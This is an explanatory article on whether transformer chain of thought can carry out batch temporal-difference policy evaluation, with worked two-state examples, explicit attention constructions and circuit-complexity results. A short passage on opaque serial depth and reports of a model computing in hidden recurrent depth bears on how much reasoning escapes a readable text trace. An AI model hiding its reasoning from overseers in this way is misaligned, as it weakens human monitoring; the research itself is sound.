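# Chain of thought as iterative computation: can a language model evaluate a policy by generating tokens?

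## What are policy evaluation and chain of thought?

Policy evaluation is a basic problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting for reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Evaluating a policy means estimating how much reward an agent will collect, starting from each situation, if it follows that rule. The usual methods start with a rough guess and correct it repeatedly.

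Chain of thought is the text that a language model generates before giving an answer. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) describes it as an English-language scratchpad in which existing frontier models keep track of their ideas. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

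A computation that needs many repetitions is hard to fit into one pass through a network with a fixed number of layers. But a language model runs its network again for each token it generates, with the earlier tokens as input. Generated tokens could therefore supply the repetitions that policy evaluation needs, with each token holding the next estimate. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can evaluate a policy this way. It is much less certain whether the language models people use do anything similar.

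### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make, so we can average the rewards and transition probabilities over the actions the policy would take. This gives a Markov reward process, which is all that policy evaluation needs. It has states, a probability p(s′|s) of moving from state s to state s′, and a reward r(s) on leaving s.

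Later rewards normally count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less: a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The value function v(s) is the expected sum of these discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s]

For example, a process might have two states, A and B. From either state, the next state is A or B with probability 1/2 each. The reward is 1 on leaving A and 0 on leaving B, and the discount factor is 0.5. A must have a higher value than B because leaving it gives an immediate reward, but B also has some value because it leads to A half the time.

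The exact values follow from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It states that the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next:

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′), summed over all next states s′

For the two states this gives

v(A) = 1 + 0.5 × [½ v(A) + ½ v(B)]

v(B) = 0 + 0.5 × [½ v(A) + ½ v(B)]

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives v(A) − v(B) = 1. Substituting v(B) + 1 for v(A) in the lower line gives v(B) = 0.5 v(B) + 0.25, so v(B) = 0.5 and v(A) = 1.5. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the same values. The expected reward at every step after the first is 1/2, and the discounts 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, so these later rewards are worth 0.5 from either state. State A also gives an immediate reward of 1.

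### Estimating values by repeated correction

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but a process with thousands of states has thousands of equations, and it is often simpler to use the Bellman equation as an update. Each update puts the current guesses into the right-hand side and takes the result as the new guesses. Starting from zero for both states, the estimates for A and B become (1, 0), then (1.25, 0.25), then (1.375, 0.375). After the first update, each further update halves the error. An update is called a contraction if it always brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. The discount factor guarantees that this update is a contraction.

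This procedure requires the transition probabilities, which an agent rarely has. It may have only a trajectory, which is a list of the states it passed through and the rewards it received. Temporal difference (TD) learning works from such data by correcting each estimate using the next one, without waiting for the outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains this with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a conventional method waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

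For a large number of states it is impractical to store a separate estimate for each, so the theory uses linear estimates. A list of numbers x(s), called features, describes each state, and a list of weights w turns the features into a value:

v(s) = x(s)·w

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In the two-state example x(A) can be (1, 0) and x(B) can be (0, 1), in which case w is simply the pair of estimates. (These weights belong to the value estimate. They are separate from the parameters of a neural network, which people also call weights.)

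Suppose the agent leaves a state with features x, receives reward R and arrives in a state with features x′. The TD update is

w ← w + α (R + γ x′·w − x·w) x

The term in brackets, called the TD error, is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the state just left. The step size α sets how far the update moves the weights.

Batch TD averages this correction over all n transitions of a trajectory before it changes the weights, and then goes through the same trajectory again. Writing w_k for the weights after k updates,

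w_{k+1} = w_k + (α/n) Σ (R_{j+1} + γ x_{j+1}·w_k − x_j·w_k) x_j, summed over j = 0, …, n − 1

Let the trajectory in the example be A, A, B, B, A, which contains each of the four possible transitions once, and let α be 1. When both estimates are zero, the two transitions out of A have a TD error of 1 and the two out of B have a TD error of 0. Averaging the corrections over the four transitions gives w₁ = (0.5, 0). On the second pass, the errors are 0.75 for A to A, 0.5 for A to B, 0.25 for B to A, and 0 for B to B. Adding the average correction to w₁ gives w₂ = (0.8125, 0.0625).

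The estimate for state B did not change on the first pass. B gives no reward itself, so its estimate can rise only after the estimate for A has risen. Sutton described the same effect in a longer chain. If a walk passes through three states and then ends in success, a single TD pass changes only the prediction for the last of them. Each further presentation of the same walk carries the change back one more state. Sutton also pointed out that when the data are already stored, one can work through a walk backward and get the whole effect in a single presentation, but the update then no longer runs step by step as the data arrive. Working backward helps less in a process like the one above, where A and B keep leading back to each other.

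Sutton proved that repeatedly presenting the same data to TD makes its estimates converge, provided that the process eventually ends, the features are linearly independent and the step size is small enough. The estimates converge to the values that would be exactly right if the observed transition frequencies were the true probabilities. More generally, the weights at which the average TD correction is zero are called the TD fixed point. In the trajectory A, A, B, B, A, the frequencies happen to match the true probabilities, so batch TD converges to 1.5 and 0.5. A less representative trajectory would lead to different values, and running the update more times would not correct them.

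Sutton tested this on 100 sets of ten random walks, presenting each set until the weights stopped changing. TD predicted the true probabilities better than a rule that fitted its predictions directly to the final outcomes, even though that rule minimises the error on the walks it has seen. One can also solve for TD's estimates directly, but by Sutton's count this takes memory that grows with the square of the number of states and computation that grows with up to the cube. TD needs memory in proportion to the number of states.

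### How a transformer generates tokens

A transformer represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the operation that carries information from one position in the sequence to another is attention. From every vector, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value (a "value" in this sense has nothing to do with expected reward). The product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and the output at each position is the sum of the value vectors in those proportions. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole operation as

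W_v Z softmax(Zᵀ W_kᵀ W_q Z)

where the columns of Z are the token vectors and the three matrices W hold the parameters that training sets. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Its outputs are then plain sums of products of the inputs, which makes it far easier to analyse, and much of the theory on transformers and TD learning relies on it.

Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input. A TD update has the same form, since it adds a correction to an old estimate. In batch TD, that correction is a sum over data, like the output of attention. The proof by Xie and colleagues uses both similarities.

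Language models generate text autoregressively, one token at a time. A forward pass, or one run through all the layers, produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A chain of thought consists of tokens that the model generates before its answer. Generating them takes extra passes, and every later pass can use them.

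The model's parameters do not change while it generates tokens, so if it gets better at a task during generation, the improvement has to come from what is in the sequence. Researchers call this in-context learning, or in-context reinforcement learning when the task involves rewards. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe the version relevant here, in which the prompt contains a trajectory and a state, and the transformer outputs an estimate of that state's value.

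### The limit on serial steps

A transformer processes the positions in its input in parallel, but its layers run one after another. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but hardly any sequential steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the number of sequential steps as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, between the input and output of a forward pass. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, which has 27 billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the input raises the bound by only 20 operations.

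Repeated updates run into this limit because each one needs the result of the one before. A 30-layer network that performs one update per layer would always perform 30 updates, but the number needed varies widely between problems. When the transition probabilities are known, guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the largest error takes seven Bellman updates with a discount factor of 0.5 and 459 with a discount factor of 0.99.

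A single forward pass might still be able to evaluate a policy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes, which means finding the best actions, as a problem that computers can solve in reasonable time but that, on widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot. Evaluating a fixed policy only requires solving a system of linear equations, and known parallel algorithms do this in a number of serial steps that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the system's size. The depth limit therefore matters for methods that repeat a simple update, as TD does, and much less for policy evaluation itself.

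Generating tokens lets a transformer perform more sequential steps than it has layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in an ordinary transformer, information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the chain of thought. The last layer's output becomes a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A network with L layers that generates k tokens can therefore apply up to k × L layers in sequence, and even a single layer can repeat an update indefinitely. In policy evaluation, the prompt contains the trajectory and a starting estimate w₀. The first pass produces w₁, which joins the sequence, and the next pass combines w₁ with the same trajectory to produce w₂.

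In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the depth of a forward pass in models with public weights has grown slowly in recent years, and that developers have obtained more serial computation through longer written reasoning. They counted depth slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and put every model with public weights that reasons in text at a depth of 17,000 or less.

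OpenAI's Astra model may be a partial exception. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model repeats some computation inside the network. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the depth of a pass is still bounded, though the bound may be higher than before.

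### Three claims to keep apart

Here, "policy evaluation over generated steps" means that the model repeats an update on data already in the prompt. The policy being evaluated is the one that produced the trajectory. The phrase could also suggest a model that scores each line of its own reasoning by how promising it looks, but this section does not use it that way. Generating tokens adds no new data, so further steps can only extract more from the same trajectory.

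The idea that chain of thought can evaluate a policy covers three claims, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

One claim is that some choice of parameters makes every generated token hold exactly the next batch TD estimate. This is a mathematical claim, and Xie and colleagues prove it for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention and a prompt laid out in a particular way. In their setting a token is a vector of numbers and can hold an estimate directly, whereas a language model has to pick its tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

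The claim that training produces such a network needs separate support. Parameters that could only be found by working them out on paper would reveal little about networks that learn from examples. Even if a proof shows that certain parameters give the lowest possible training error, training may settle on others that do as well or nearly as well. Experiments therefore matter as well as proofs, and Xie and colleagues offer both on a small scale.

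The claim of most practical interest is that deployed language models work this way when they reason in text. Neither a construction nor a small trained network can establish this, and Xie and colleagues list linear attention and the small scale of their experiments as limitations. Correct answers from a language model would not establish it either. Given the two-state process in words, a model could write out the two Bellman equations and solve them by substitution, reaching 1.5 and 0.5 without any TD updates. Distinguishing the two methods would require examining the intermediate estimates and testing whether changing them changes the answer.

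## How can one generated token carry out one learning update?

Xie and colleagues put the transitions in the prompt and the current weights in the newest token. A single layer of linear attention then computes the next batch TD estimate. Their proof that the result is exact takes a few lines of matrix multiplication, and the two-state example is small enough that we can check the result numerically.

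### The layout of the prompt

The prompt is a matrix Z whose columns are the tokens. If each state has d features, every column contains 3d + 1 numbers in four blocks:

- the d features of the state the agent left
- the d features of the state it reached, multiplied by the discount factor γ
- the reward, which is a single number
- d places for weights

The first n columns each hold one transition of the n-transition trajectory, with zeros in the weight block. The last column has zeros in both feature blocks, a 1 in the reward row and the starting weights w₀ in the weight block. Xie and colleagues start from w₀ = 0.

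The two-state example has two features and four transitions, so its first prompt has seven rows and five columns. For the trajectory A, A, B, B, A and γ = 0.5 it looks like this:

| Block | A to A | A to B | B to B | B to A | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Discounted features of the next state | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
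| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | w₀ = (0, 0) |

A context column contains everything needed to compute a TD error except the current weights, which are in the last column. Attention multiplies pairs of columns, so it can combine the two.

Wang and colleagues had already built transformers that perform one TD update per layer, using context columns made of features, discounted next features and rewards. The last column contained the features of a query state, and the network returned a value for only that state. A column of weights instead gives the value of every state, and the network can take it as input for the next update.

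### The two parameter matrices

A layer of linear attention with a residual connection computes

Z + (1/n) P Z (Zᵀ Q Z)

Here Q merges the query and key matrices, and P merges the value matrix with the projection that follows it. The layer produces an output for every column, but generation keeps only the last one and appends it to the unchanged prompt. If z is the newest column, the last output is

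z + (1/n) Σ (zᵢᵀ Q z) P zᵢ, summed over all columns zᵢ, including z itself

The number zᵢᵀ Q z is the attention score between column i and the newest column. It sets how much of the vector P zᵢ the layer adds to the result.

Xie and colleagues choose these matrices, with the blocks in the same order as in the prompt (features, discounted next features, reward, weights):

```
      [  0    0    0    0 ]            [  0    0    0   -I ]
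P  =  [  0    0    0    0 ]      Q  =  [  0    0    0    I ]
      [  0    0    0    0 ]            [  0    0    1    0 ]
      [ αI    0    0    0 ]            [  0    0    0    0 ]
```

I is the d × d identity matrix, and each 0 is a block of zeros. Q has three nonzero blocks. The −I copies the newest column's weights into the feature position and reverses their sign. The I below it copies the same weights into the position of the next state's features. The 1 leaves the entry in the reward row where it is. P has one nonzero block, αI, which multiplies a column's features by the step size α and places them in the weight position.

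The prompt includes the discount factor γ, so the same network can evaluate a policy under any γ, but the step size is stored in the parameters and is the same for every task. Other matrices would also work. For instance, doubling P and halving Q leaves the output unchanged.

### The proof

Let the newest column be (0, 0, 1, w_k). Multiplying it by Q gives (−w_k, w_k, 1, 0). The attention score of a context column (x, γx′, R, 0) is the dot product of these two vectors:

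−x·w_k + γx′·w_k + R

This is the TD error of that transition. The 1 in the last column is there so that the reward enters this sum unchanged.

P turns the same context column into (0, 0, 0, αx). Multiplying this by the score gives α times the TD error times x, which is the TD correction for one transition. Adding up the corrections and dividing by n gives the average correction over the trajectory.

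The sum also runs over the columns that hold weights, which are the newest column and all earlier estimates. Each has a 1 in the reward row, so its score is exactly 1. These columns still add nothing to the sum, because P uses only the feature block, which is empty in them.

Lastly, the residual connection adds the newest column, giving the output (0, 0, 1, w_{k+1}). Here w_{k+1} is w_k plus the average correction, which is the batch TD update. The output has the same layout as the newest column, with zeros in the feature blocks and a 1 in the reward row, so the network can append it to the prompt and repeat the calculation. By induction, every later token holds the next batch TD estimate.

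### The example, token by token

With α = 1, the first two generated tokens hold the weights (0.5, 0) and (0.8125, 0.0625), the same values that the hand calculation gave. To produce the third, Q turns the newest column into

(−0.8125, −0.0625 | 0.8125, 0.0625 | 1 | 0, 0)

The column for the transition from B to B is (0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0). Its score is −0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.0625 = −0.03125, so this transition lowers the estimate for B slightly. The transition from B to A has a score of 0.34375 and raises it. Adding the two scores and dividing by 4 gives 0.078125, so the estimate for B rises from 0.0625 to 0.140625. The same calculation for A gives 1.015625.

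| Token | Score, A to A | Score, A to B | Score, B to B | Score, B to A | Weights in the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | (0.8125, 0.0625) |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.219 | −0.031 | 0.344 | (1.0156, 0.1406) |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.055 | −0.070 | 0.367 | (1.1523, 0.2148) |
| 10 | 0.288 | −0.211 | −0.213 | 0.286 | (1.4432, 0.4442) |
| 20 | 0.252 | −0.248 | −0.248 | 0.252 | (1.4968, 0.4968) |

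The weights approach the true values, 1.5 and 0.5. The attention scores settle at 0.25 and −0.25 rather than zero, because moving to A always turns out a little better than the estimate and moving to B a little worse. Once these differences cancel out for each state, the average correction is zero and the tokens stop changing.

### Only the newest token matters

This procedure is a loop that repeatedly updates one variable. A language model runs the loop by generating tokens, adding each new value to the sequence instead of overwriting the old one. Once the token for w₂ exists, deleting w₀ and w₁ from the sequence would not change w₃.

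Changing the newest token does change the tokens that follow. If someone replaced w₂ with (3, 3), the next token would hold (2.75, 2.25), the result of applying one TD update to the inserted value. Later tokens would still approach the fixed point (1.5, 0.5), because in this example every update moves the estimate closer to it from any starting value.

Other chains can make use of their earlier tokens. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, studied a similar network that solves linear regression problems. Their network came to approximate the Heavy-Ball method, which adds a momentum term to each update:

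β (w_k − w_{k−1})

The momentum term carries the estimate further in the direction it last moved, so computing it requires both the current and previous estimates. With the matrix Q above, all earlier estimates have the same attention score, so the layer cannot pick out the previous one. Cai and Cao add a block to each weight token that marks its position in the chain. The attention score between two weight tokens can then depend on their positions, and another nonzero block in the value matrix copies earlier weights into the new token. In their experiments, with chains of up to 24 steps, the network with position markers closely matched a well-tuned Heavy-Ball method, while the same network without them did about as well as ordinary gradient descent.

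### The linear regression design behind it

Xie and colleagues adapted their prompt from *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), which studies linear regression. The prompt contains n examples, each with an input vector xᵢ and an output yᵢ = xᵢ·w\*, and the network has to find the hidden weights w\*. As in the TD construction, the examples fill the context columns, and a separate column holds the current estimate of w\* and a 1.

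In this design the attention score of an example is xᵢ·w − yᵢ, the error of the current prediction. The value matrix turns the example into −ηxᵢ, where η is the learning rate. One pass through the layer therefore gives

w_{k+1} = w_k − (η/n) Σ (xᵢ·w_k − yᵢ) xᵢ

This is one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. If the discount factor is zero, the TD update is the same formula with the reward in place of yᵢ. To get from regression to TD, Xie and colleagues added a block of discounted next features to the prompt and a block to Q that multiplies those features by the weights.

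Huang and colleagues also worked out what a single layer can do without generating intermediate tokens. They assumed that the inputs and the hidden weights are random, with independent normally distributed entries. Under that assumption, the best possible single pass performs one gradient descent step with learning rate n/(n + d + 1). The expected loss that remains, measured as half the squared distance from w\*, is

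d(d + 1) / (2(n + d + 1))

For 10 features and 20 examples this is about 1.8, compared with 5 before the step. The loss remains above zero because one gradient step is too little computation. The data are sufficient, since 20 noise-free examples determine 10 weights exactly. The same layer can bring the loss close to zero when the number of generated steps is proportional to the logarithm of d and there are somewhat more examples than features.

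*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) also gives explicit parameters, with which a block of linear attention carries out SARSA and actor-critic updates. These reinforcement learning methods improve a policy as well as evaluating it.

### Why a TD update is not a gradient step

Gradient descent starts from a function that measures error and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. The TD update looks like gradient descent on the squared TD error, but the TD error contains the weights twice. They appear in the estimate for the state just left, x·w, and again in the target, R + γx′·w. TD treats the target as a fixed number and adjusts only the estimate, which is why Wang and colleagues describe it as a semi-gradient method. Taking both appearances into account gives a different rule, called the residual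 gradient method:

w ← w + α (R + γx′·w − x·w)(x − γx′)

Only the last factor has changed. The one-layer construction could carry out this rule too. The context columns already contain γx′, so adding a block −αI to P, next to αI, would be enough.

The two rules give different answers in the two-state example. Repeated over the same trajectory, the residual gradient method converges to 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The squared TD errors of these values add up to 0.20 over the four transitions, compared with 0.25 for the true values. Part of the squared error comes from chance, because the next state is random and A is worth more than B. The residual gradient method reduces this part by moving the two estimates closer together, which makes them wrong, while TD keeps the correct gap of 1.

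TD might still be gradient descent on some other function. In the two-state example it is. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved this for every reversible process, meaning one in which, in the long run, the agent moves from any state s to any state s′ as often as from s′ to s. All two-state processes in which the agent keeps visiting both states are reversible, since it can only leave A for B as often as it comes back. If e_A and e_B are the errors in the two estimates, the function for the example is

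¼ (e_A² + e_B²) + ⅛ (e_A − e_B)²

and each batch TD update with α = 1 subtracts half of its gradient. The errors are measured from the true values, which the agent does not know, but TD obtains the gradient from the transitions alone.

Most processes are not reversible. Suppose A always leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. Raising the estimate for B increases the correction to A, because A leads to B, but raising the estimate for A has no effect on the correction to B. If the corrections were the gradient of some function, these two effects would have to be equal, because the order of partial derivatives doesn't matter. So TD does not perform gradient descent on any function in this process.

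According to *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020), TD still converges because its average step makes as much progress towards the fixed point as a gradient step would. Liu and Olshevsky define a function of the same kind as Ollivier's, but measure errors from the TD fixed point. The average TD direction and half the downhill gradient of this function have the same component along the line to the fixed point, and differ only in their sideways movement. In the three-state cycle, this sideways movement makes the estimates spiral inwards. Xie and colleagues' error bounds for generated tokens also depend on this steady progress towards the fixed point.

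Liu and Olshevsky's argument requires value estimates that are linear in the weights, as they are in the construction. TD can diverge when a neural network computes the estimates. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) describes the convergence of such *semi-gradient* updates as still poorly understood outside a few special cases.

### What the construction assumes

The theorem is exact, but it depends on several conditions that ordinary language models do not meet.

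A generated token has to hold real numbers at full precision. In the example, the weights in token 3 take six decimal places to write exactly, and those in token 10 take twenty. A language model that reasons in text would have to round them. The closest counterparts among language models generate "continuous thoughts", vectors that go back into the network without first becoming words. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses a transformer of this type on a different task, finding which of two points in a graph can be reached.

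The output also has to be deterministic. Here the next token is the layer's output, but a language model usually draws its next token at random, so the same prompt could lead to different estimates.

Attention has to be linear because the scores serve as TD errors, which can be negative. Softmax would turn them into positive proportions, so with the same P and the example's features, the estimates could only rise. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, constructs a softmax transformer with two attention operations side by side. Its layers carry out a modified algorithm, which the paper calls weighted softmax TD.

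Softmax also averages over all the tokens it attends to, while the layer in the construction always divides by n, the number of transitions, however long the chain grows. If the layer divided by the total number of columns instead, each new token would shrink the next step. In the example, token 20 would then hold about (1.32, 0.34) instead of (1.50, 0.50).

Someone has to arrange the prompt by hand so that each context column holds two successive states and the reward between them in separate rows, with γ already multiplied in. Models that learn from raw interaction usually don't receive input in this form. The one in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), for instance, gets separate tokens for the observation, action and reward of each transition. A network given this input would have to combine the three tokens before it could compute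 a TD error. An additional layer might do this, since the transformer in *Emergence of Superposition* uses its first layer to copy information between positions.

The network is also given its features, which limit how accurate its estimates can become. If A and B shared a single feature equal to 1, the network would have to give them the same value. Batch TD would converge to 1 for both states, and generating more tokens would never make the estimates differ. A language model that reads a description of a problem would have to find useful features itself.

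The construction has no stopping rule, so the network produces another list of weights for as long as someone keeps running it. To get the value of a particular state, the user has to choose when to stop and multiply the last weights by that state's features.

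## Why generate tokens if the network's layers can iterate?

A transformer's layers run one after another, so it can repeat a TD update without generating tokens. The networks that Wang and colleagues built perform one update per layer, so the number of layers limits the number of updates. Generating tokens removes that limit, but so does running the same layers in a loop. Other ways to evaluate a policy need far fewer serial steps than TD.

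### One update per layer

The prompt has the same context columns as in the token construction, but without the block for weights. Its last column holds the features of the query state, and a mask stops the network from treating that column as data.

The network keeps track of the weights w indirectly, in the bottom row of the prompt, which starts out as the list of rewards. After l layers, the bottom entry of a context column is

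R + γx′·w_l − x·w_l

This is the TD error of that transition under the weights w_l. Each layer uses the current errors to work out what the errors would be after one more update:

w_{l+1} = w_l + (1/n) C_l Σ (R_{j+1} + γ x_{j+1}·w_l − x_j·w_l) x_j

In the last column, γx′ and R are zero, so the bottom entry is −x(s)·w_l, the negative of the estimated value of state s.

In the two-state example with α = 1, the bottom row goes through the same numbers that appeared as attention scores when the network generated tokens, so the value estimates are the same too.

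A network with L layers performs L updates and then stops. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the design with 15 layers on 300 randomly generated tasks, and its error fell as the context grew. In the two-state example, 15 layers reach 1.487 and 0.487, close to the true values of 1.5 and 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.5, the true values are 50.5 and 49.5, but the same 15 layers reach only 4.1 and 3.1.

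One advantage of separate layers over repeated passes is that each layer can have its own parameters. Layer l performs ordinary batch TD if its matrix C_l equals αI, but α can differ between layers. In the original example, a layer with α = 2 produces (1, 0) and a second layer with α = 4 adds (0.5, 0.5), which gives the exact answer. However, these step sizes only suit this process, and a network that has to evaluate many policies can't have its step sizes tuned to each one.

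Wang and colleagues also found parameters for three related algorithms.

TD(λ) corrects earlier states as well as the state just left. A state one step back receives λ times the correction, a state two steps back λ² times, and so on. With λ = 0 this is ordinary TD. With λ = 1 it becomes a Monte Carlo method, which learns from the rewards that actually followed and doesn't rely on the estimate for the next state. To implement it, Wang and colleagues changed only the mask, filling it with powers of λ. (The usual definition of TD(λ) uses powers of γλ.)

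The residual gradient method needs only two more blocks in Q.

Average-reward TD is for problems without discounting. It measures how much better or worse than the long-run average an agent does after starting in a given state. The algorithm must estimate the average reward and the values at the same time, so the network needs a second attention head and an extra row in the prompt for storage. The update replaces each reward R_j with R_j − r̄_j, where r̄_j is the average of the first j rewards.

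In their experiments training produced ordinary TD, and they left open whether it could also produce these variants.

### Layers with softmax attention

These constructions all use linear attention. The softmax construction in *Beyond Linear Attention* handles negative TD errors by putting the signed errors in the vectors that attention adds up, rather than in the attention scores. The softmax proportions only determine how much each error counts.

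The resulting algorithm, weighted softmax TD, keeps an estimate for each state in place of a list of weights. With a step size of 1, as in the paper, one layer computes

v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + Σ K(s_k, s) δ_k, summed over all transitions k

Here δ_k is the TD error of transition k and s_k is the state it left. The proportion K depends on how similar the features of the two states are:

K(s_k, s) = exp(x(s)·x(s_k)) / Σ exp(x(s)·x(s_m)), summed over all transitions m

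Each state's estimate therefore moves by a weighted average of all the TD errors, with errors from similar states counting for more. The layer must also give each transition the latest estimate for its next state. A second attention head does this by repeating the calculation, shifting the results by one column and multiplying them by γ.

In the two-state example, when the layer updates A, it gives 73.1% of the weight to transitions out of A and 26.9% to transitions out of B. The first layer produces values of 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B. B gains value after one layer, whereas ordinary batch TD took two updates, but only because the softmax mixes A's errors into B's update.

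Too much mixing could prevent convergence, so the paper's convergence theorem assumes that every state gives most of its weight to its own transitions. In the long run this share must exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 75% for γ = 0.5 and 99.5% for γ = 0.99. The example has γ = 0.5 and a share of 73.1%, slightly below the threshold. Its estimates still converge to 1.5 and 0.5, with the error roughly halving at each layer, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Doubling the features would raise the share to 98.2%.

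The theorem also assumes that the trajectory visits every state. It bounds the largest error by the sum of two terms. Each layer multiplies the first by 1 − C, where C must be less than (1 − γ)/2, and the second depends on the length of the context. With γ = 0.99 and 15 layers, the guaranteed reduction in the first term is less than 8%, so the number of layers limits this network as well.

### What a single layer cannot do

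The limit is most severe for a network with one layer. In the regression problem of Huang and colleagues, one pass through such a network amounts to a single gradient step at best, which leaves an error of order d²/n for d features and n examples. This error approaches zero as n grows with d fixed, but it grows almost in proportion to d when n is only somewhat larger than d. Generating about log d steps brings the error close to zero, and with a constant learning rate about that many steps are necessary.

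This bound does not directly apply to trajectories, but for policy evaluation there is a simpler argument. Consider a process with one state, a feature equal to 1 and a reward of 1 at every step. Its value is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

In a single pass, one layer of linear attention multiplies pairs of entries within each context column. Since γ appears in these columns only as a factor of the next state's features, the output can contain γ² but no higher power. No quadratic in γ stays close to 1/(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1, so no choice of parameters works for every discount factor. With generated tokens and α = 1, each TD update adds one more term of the series 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ).

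A one-layer TD network that starts from zero weights does even less than this limit allows. Wang and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't need the next state's features. Its estimates are all zero, so the TD error is the reward.

The network can also avoid the limit by looping its layers, without writing any tokens. Huang and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can learn to solve the regression problem to high accuracy with about log d loops. An earlier analysis had given a bound for looped networks no better than the one for a single step.

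The construction by Xie and colleagues can also run as a loop. Applying the layer to the whole prompt puts numbers into the empty weight blocks of the context columns, but the update of the newest column never uses those blocks. Running the layer 20 times in the two-state example gives 1.4968 and 0.4968, the same values as generating 20 tokens. For this algorithm, generating tokens therefore gives no more computing power than a loop.

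### What longer chains make possible in general

Some problems might need tokens even if policy evaluation doesn't. Researchers study this with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. One resource is the depth of a circuit, which is the length of the longest chain of logic gates from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so a shallow circuit is a fast parallel computation.

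The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The gates may take any number of inputs and include a majority gate, which outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. Without majority gates, the class is AC⁰, which is strictly smaller. Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) lowered this limit to AC⁰ for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

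They also proved that such a network can compute anything a circuit with T gates can by generating T tokens, provided the network's vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. Each token can hold the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention looks up the gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, and the rest of the network computes the result. This construction uses the sequence as memory, whereas the TD construction needs only its newest token.

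Li and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks. One was modular addition, which parallel circuits handle easily. The others were composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit, all of which researchers believe to be serial. Networks that generated a chain of thought needed only a few layers to solve the serial tasks, while networks without one needed many layers or failed.

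How much a chain helps depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, distinguished three cases:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the network can solve only problems that need very little memory. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which so short a chain would help.
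- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the network can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.
- If it grows as a power of the input length, the network can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The last two results are for idealised attention and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation that transformers use.

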